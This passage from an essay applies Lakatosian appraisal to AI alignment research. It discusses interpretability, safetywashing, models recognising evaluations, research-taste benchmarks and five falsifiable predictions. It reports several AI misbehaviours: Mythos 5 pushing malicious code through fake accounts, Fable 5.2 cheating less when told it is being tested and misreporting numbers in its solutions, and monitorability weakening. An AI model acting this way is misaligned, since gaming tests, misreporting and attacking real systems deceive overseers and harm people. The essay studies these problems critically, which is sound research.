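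Lindsey gave some reasons for the decision that were about urgency. Models had misbehaved in the real world, and newer ones could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. He also wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Only this second kind of reason provides much evidence about the programme's prospects, and an outsider cannot tell how much each kind contributed to the decision.

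Meanwhile, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original aim had much better prospects than he had feared. Many researchers had accepted superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. One famous neuron, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second model to untangle the first before they studied it. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition in 2019, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it.

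In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he put the share of neurons with one main job at roughly 90%. The figures come from different models, tools and thresholds, so the improvement is hard to measure, and he calls his view a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but recalled that researchers had wanted interpretability to reveal problems that arise in unexpected situations. An explanation that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in such situations.

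An appraiser who put superposition in the hard core would have to say that Cammarata had attacked the programme, while one who put it in the protective belt could call his essay a progressive revision, provided that other laboratories confirm its predictions. An appraiser in December 2026 would also have to weigh two large teams that had moved away against one enthusiast who had not. Latsis faced a rather similar situation in 1972, when few economists were working on monopolistic competition.

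Some organisations do keep records that make it harder to drop a goal unnoticed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of the company's former safety goals. In February 2026 the company set a goal of matching the combined results of all the outsiders in its reward scheme at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It gave itself until January 2027, said how it would make the comparison, and recorded "moderate confidence" of success. It marked the goal as completed in October. Meehl would have approved of the stated standard and the deadline. But the company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal was a promise to build something rather than a prediction derived from a theory.

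Waiting longer would make appraisal easier. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) notes that a programme's state becomes really clear only afterwards, although Lakatos at first wanted people to use his terms in current debates. In AI, for example, many researchers turned away from neural networks in the 1970s, and neural networks came to dominate the field only after 2012. Alignment researchers who expect AI to surpass human abilities soon do not think they have forty years to wait. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work is 10–20% done and not on course to finish in time.

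### Safety scores that rise on their own

Meehl's crud factor let psychologists confirm predictions whether or not their theories were true. Alignment researchers have a similar problem, because a model that is more capable overall will also do better on many safety tests. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely safety scores followed capability across many models. Scores on several safety tests followed it closely, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only building a more capable model, a practice Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

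Suppose that a truthfulness score rises by half a point for each point of capability, and that a model with a capability of 60 scores 50. Its developer then uses a new safety method on a successor with a capability of 80, which scores 62. The successor would have scored about 60 without the method, so the method accounts for only about 2 of the 12 points gained.

Stronger models do not do better on every safety test, so an appraiser has to check each test separately. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models know more about making weapons, which counts against them. Capability does not make an agent behave well either. Mythos 5 was among the most capable models of its time, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they tested.

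Interpretability research has a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

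Before crediting an explanation of a network, a researcher can easily check it by applying the same method to a random network and seeing how good an explanation the method gives there. Psychologists need a large survey to make the equivalent check for crud.

Predictions of direction are also common. In May 2026 AISI warned that people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The warning came before the results, so the weakening counts as a novel fact on a strict definition. But other researchers had the same worry, and a forecast of how much each property would weaken would have been a harder test.

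### Models that recognise a test

In economics, people may change their behaviour after they learn the result of a test, whereas a language model can respond to the test while it is taking it. This matters most for alignment evaluations because, as UK AISI explains, they must test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, while other evaluations measure what it can do.

By late 2026 the newest models very often raised the possibility that they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That alone does little harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, as Anthropic asks it to.

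Anthropic also tried to measure whether models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the company's automated audits, and a judge scored each one. The judge linked awareness of a test to a definite choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had barely estimated the direction or size of the change in its model's behaviour.

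A small experiment on a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempts it to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

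These rates show how an appraiser could mistake better test recognition for less cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of tasks it thinks are real work and 7% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of an auditor's tests, it cheats in 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 34 = 20.5% of them. Now suppose its successor recognises 90% of the tests and is otherwise identical. The auditor measures 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 = 9.7% and reports that cheating has more than halved, although the successor cheats just as often in real work.

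Across a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, and Peralice nearly concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in some of its solutions, and it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task.

In a similar case, models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when testers recreated the July incident. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, since the result fits both explanations. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding what they can recognise.

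Bad results are easier to interpret. A defender of Mythos 5 might say that it attacked only because it took its targets for simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence by running the model in simulated copies of the exercise. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An appraiser who follows this advice will give more weight to one failed evaluation than to several passed ones, which is closer to Popper than to Lakatos.

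### Judges who disagree

An appraisal also depends on people's judgement of which work is promising. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test of that judgement with 92 pairs of safety research proposals and experts' choices of the better one in each pair. The best AI model matched the experts 60% of the time, and the researchers estimate that a human expert would match them 77% of the time.

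Guessing would give 50%, so 77% is only a little more than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. Judging a whole programme takes many such decisions. If two experts had a 77% chance of agreeing on each of five independent choices, they would agree on all five only about 27% of the time (0.77⁵).

In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so the best model's result in August may have been partly luck. The newer models had not improved at this test, though they had improved greatly at most other things.

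Scientists' judgements outside safety research are no easier to match. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models a research goal and its current results, and asked which direction to pursue next. The models chose the direction that the original researchers had proposed between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the researchers' choices as correct. But they found that models sometimes share a preference that the researchers did not have, so agreement among several models should not be counted as several independent judgements.

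*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared what people published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals from six models that had read the literature up to 2025. The models often took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest below the human ones on chance of success.

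Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate program carried them out. Given 40 hours on one graphics processor, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts. But these tasks were easy to verify, and the test did not cover the choice of problem. Lakatos's method is mainly for choosing what to work on, and neither the models nor the experts agree well on that.

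Experts also disagree about how much remains to be done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *How hard a problem is alignment* attributes much of the wide disagreement to differing views of how hard the problem is. If so, two appraisers could accept every result in this research and still disagree about whether it amounts to progress.

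### Experiments that researchers can repeat

Alignment researchers have a large advantage over economists, who can seldom rerun an event. A researcher can copy a model, change one line of its instructions and run it a thousand times, as peralice did on a smaller scale. AISI could rebuild the exercise from July and study what went wrong. Psychologists can also repeat experiments, but they need far more people and time, as in the shared tests of ego depletion.

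Researchers can also hold out a test, using it only to check the result of training. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, with older Claude models that had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The training examples were quite different from the test, because the person rather than the AI faced the choice, but misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

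Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

People who applied Lakatos's criteria seldom had evidence as good as that of Kutasov and colleagues. Improving a model's behaviour only on cases like its training examples counts as accommodating known facts, while improving it in a different situation as well counts as a successful new prediction. Kutasov and colleagues could check which examples the model had seen, so nobody had to argue over what they knew when they thought of the method. They also compared the method with a rival, a step that Mäki complained most economists had left out.

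The results do not establish that such training works in general. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Researchers who try a hundred methods and keep the one with the best score have partly fitted their choice to the test, even though no model trained on it. A newer model may also recognise the held-out test as a test, in which case a good score is weaker evidence than it was for older models.

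### Five predictions

The earlier record and this evidence suggest five predictions, which are this report's own inferences, not claims by the people whose work it describes. Each includes a number or a date so that it can be proven wrong.

1. **Boundaries.** If two independent groups appraise the same five alignment agendas from the same published record, they will agree on the hard core of no more than two. Critics disputed the core in half of the ten earlier cases, and alignment researchers change their aims more quickly. Agreement on three or more would refute this.
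2. **Favourable verdicts.** At least seven of the first ten published Lakatosian verdicts on alignment agendas will be favourable. Nine of the ten earlier cases included a favourable verdict, and people who work on an agenda are the likeliest to appraise it. Four or more unfavourable verdicts would refute this.
3. **Shrinking gains.** Take 20 improvements in behaviour that developers report from their own evaluations in 2026 and 2027. When outsiders repeat the evaluations on the same models, in conditions that the models do not recognise as tests, at least seven of the gains will shrink by half or more. The effect of ego depletion fell to a sixth of its published size or less, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate depended heavily on one line of text. Six or fewer would refute this.
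4. **Transfer.** Methods that developers adopt because they worked on held-out tests unlike the training examples will still work on the next generation of models more often than methods adopted for their scores on similar tests. The reason is the result of Kutasov and colleagues. If 20 methods of each kind did equally well, the prediction would be wrong.
5. **A revival.** By the end of 2031 a developer will use a detailed account of a model's mechanisms, of the kind that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now put less effort into, as evidence in deciding whether to release it. Monopolistic competition revived within five years of Latsis's verdict, and Cammarata's results give some reason for hope. If no developer has done so by then, the prediction is wrong.

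The third prediction is the most useful and the hardest to check, because outsiders must first create conditions that a model does not recognise. If nobody can, the result will stay unknown and developers' reported gains will be hard to trust. The fifth prediction is the least secure because it rests mainly on one revival in economics, and two leading teams have better information about their own field than that case provides.

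### Objections

Alignment is partly engineering, and an engineering field like bridge-building isn't degenerating just because it predicts no new facts. A monitor that stops nine in ten harmful actions is useful whichever theory of neural networks is true. Lakatos gave no credit for usefulness, so his method would undervalue such work. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares the hope of solving alignment to expecting one paper to bring permanent marital bliss. If alignment needs constant upkeep, it would be a mistake to appraise the research by whether it reaches a final success.

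The objection is right about the hard core. A team that builds monitors can borrow from several theories and drop any of them freely, so the first two predictions may matter little to it. But engineers also make predictions, especially that a method that worked on the current model will work on the next one. The method's good score on the current model is then a known fact, and its score on the next model tests the prediction. The third and fourth predictions therefore apply to a monitor or a training method as much as to a theory.

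One reader of that essay thought there was a 70% chance that the safety-minded companies are wrong to treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem, since it also raises philosophical questions. For example, a better test score cannot settle what an AI system ought to do when its users disagree.

The record is also small. The ten earlier cases are not a random sample, because appraisals that quietly settled a question would have attracted fewer replies and less notice. Even if they were random, nine favourable verdicts in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Much of the evidence about AI is only weeks old, and some of it comes from blog posts about a single model.

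Most of the ten cases also come from fields where researchers could not repeat the decisive event. Ego depletion, which laboratories could test together, is the closest match to alignment research.
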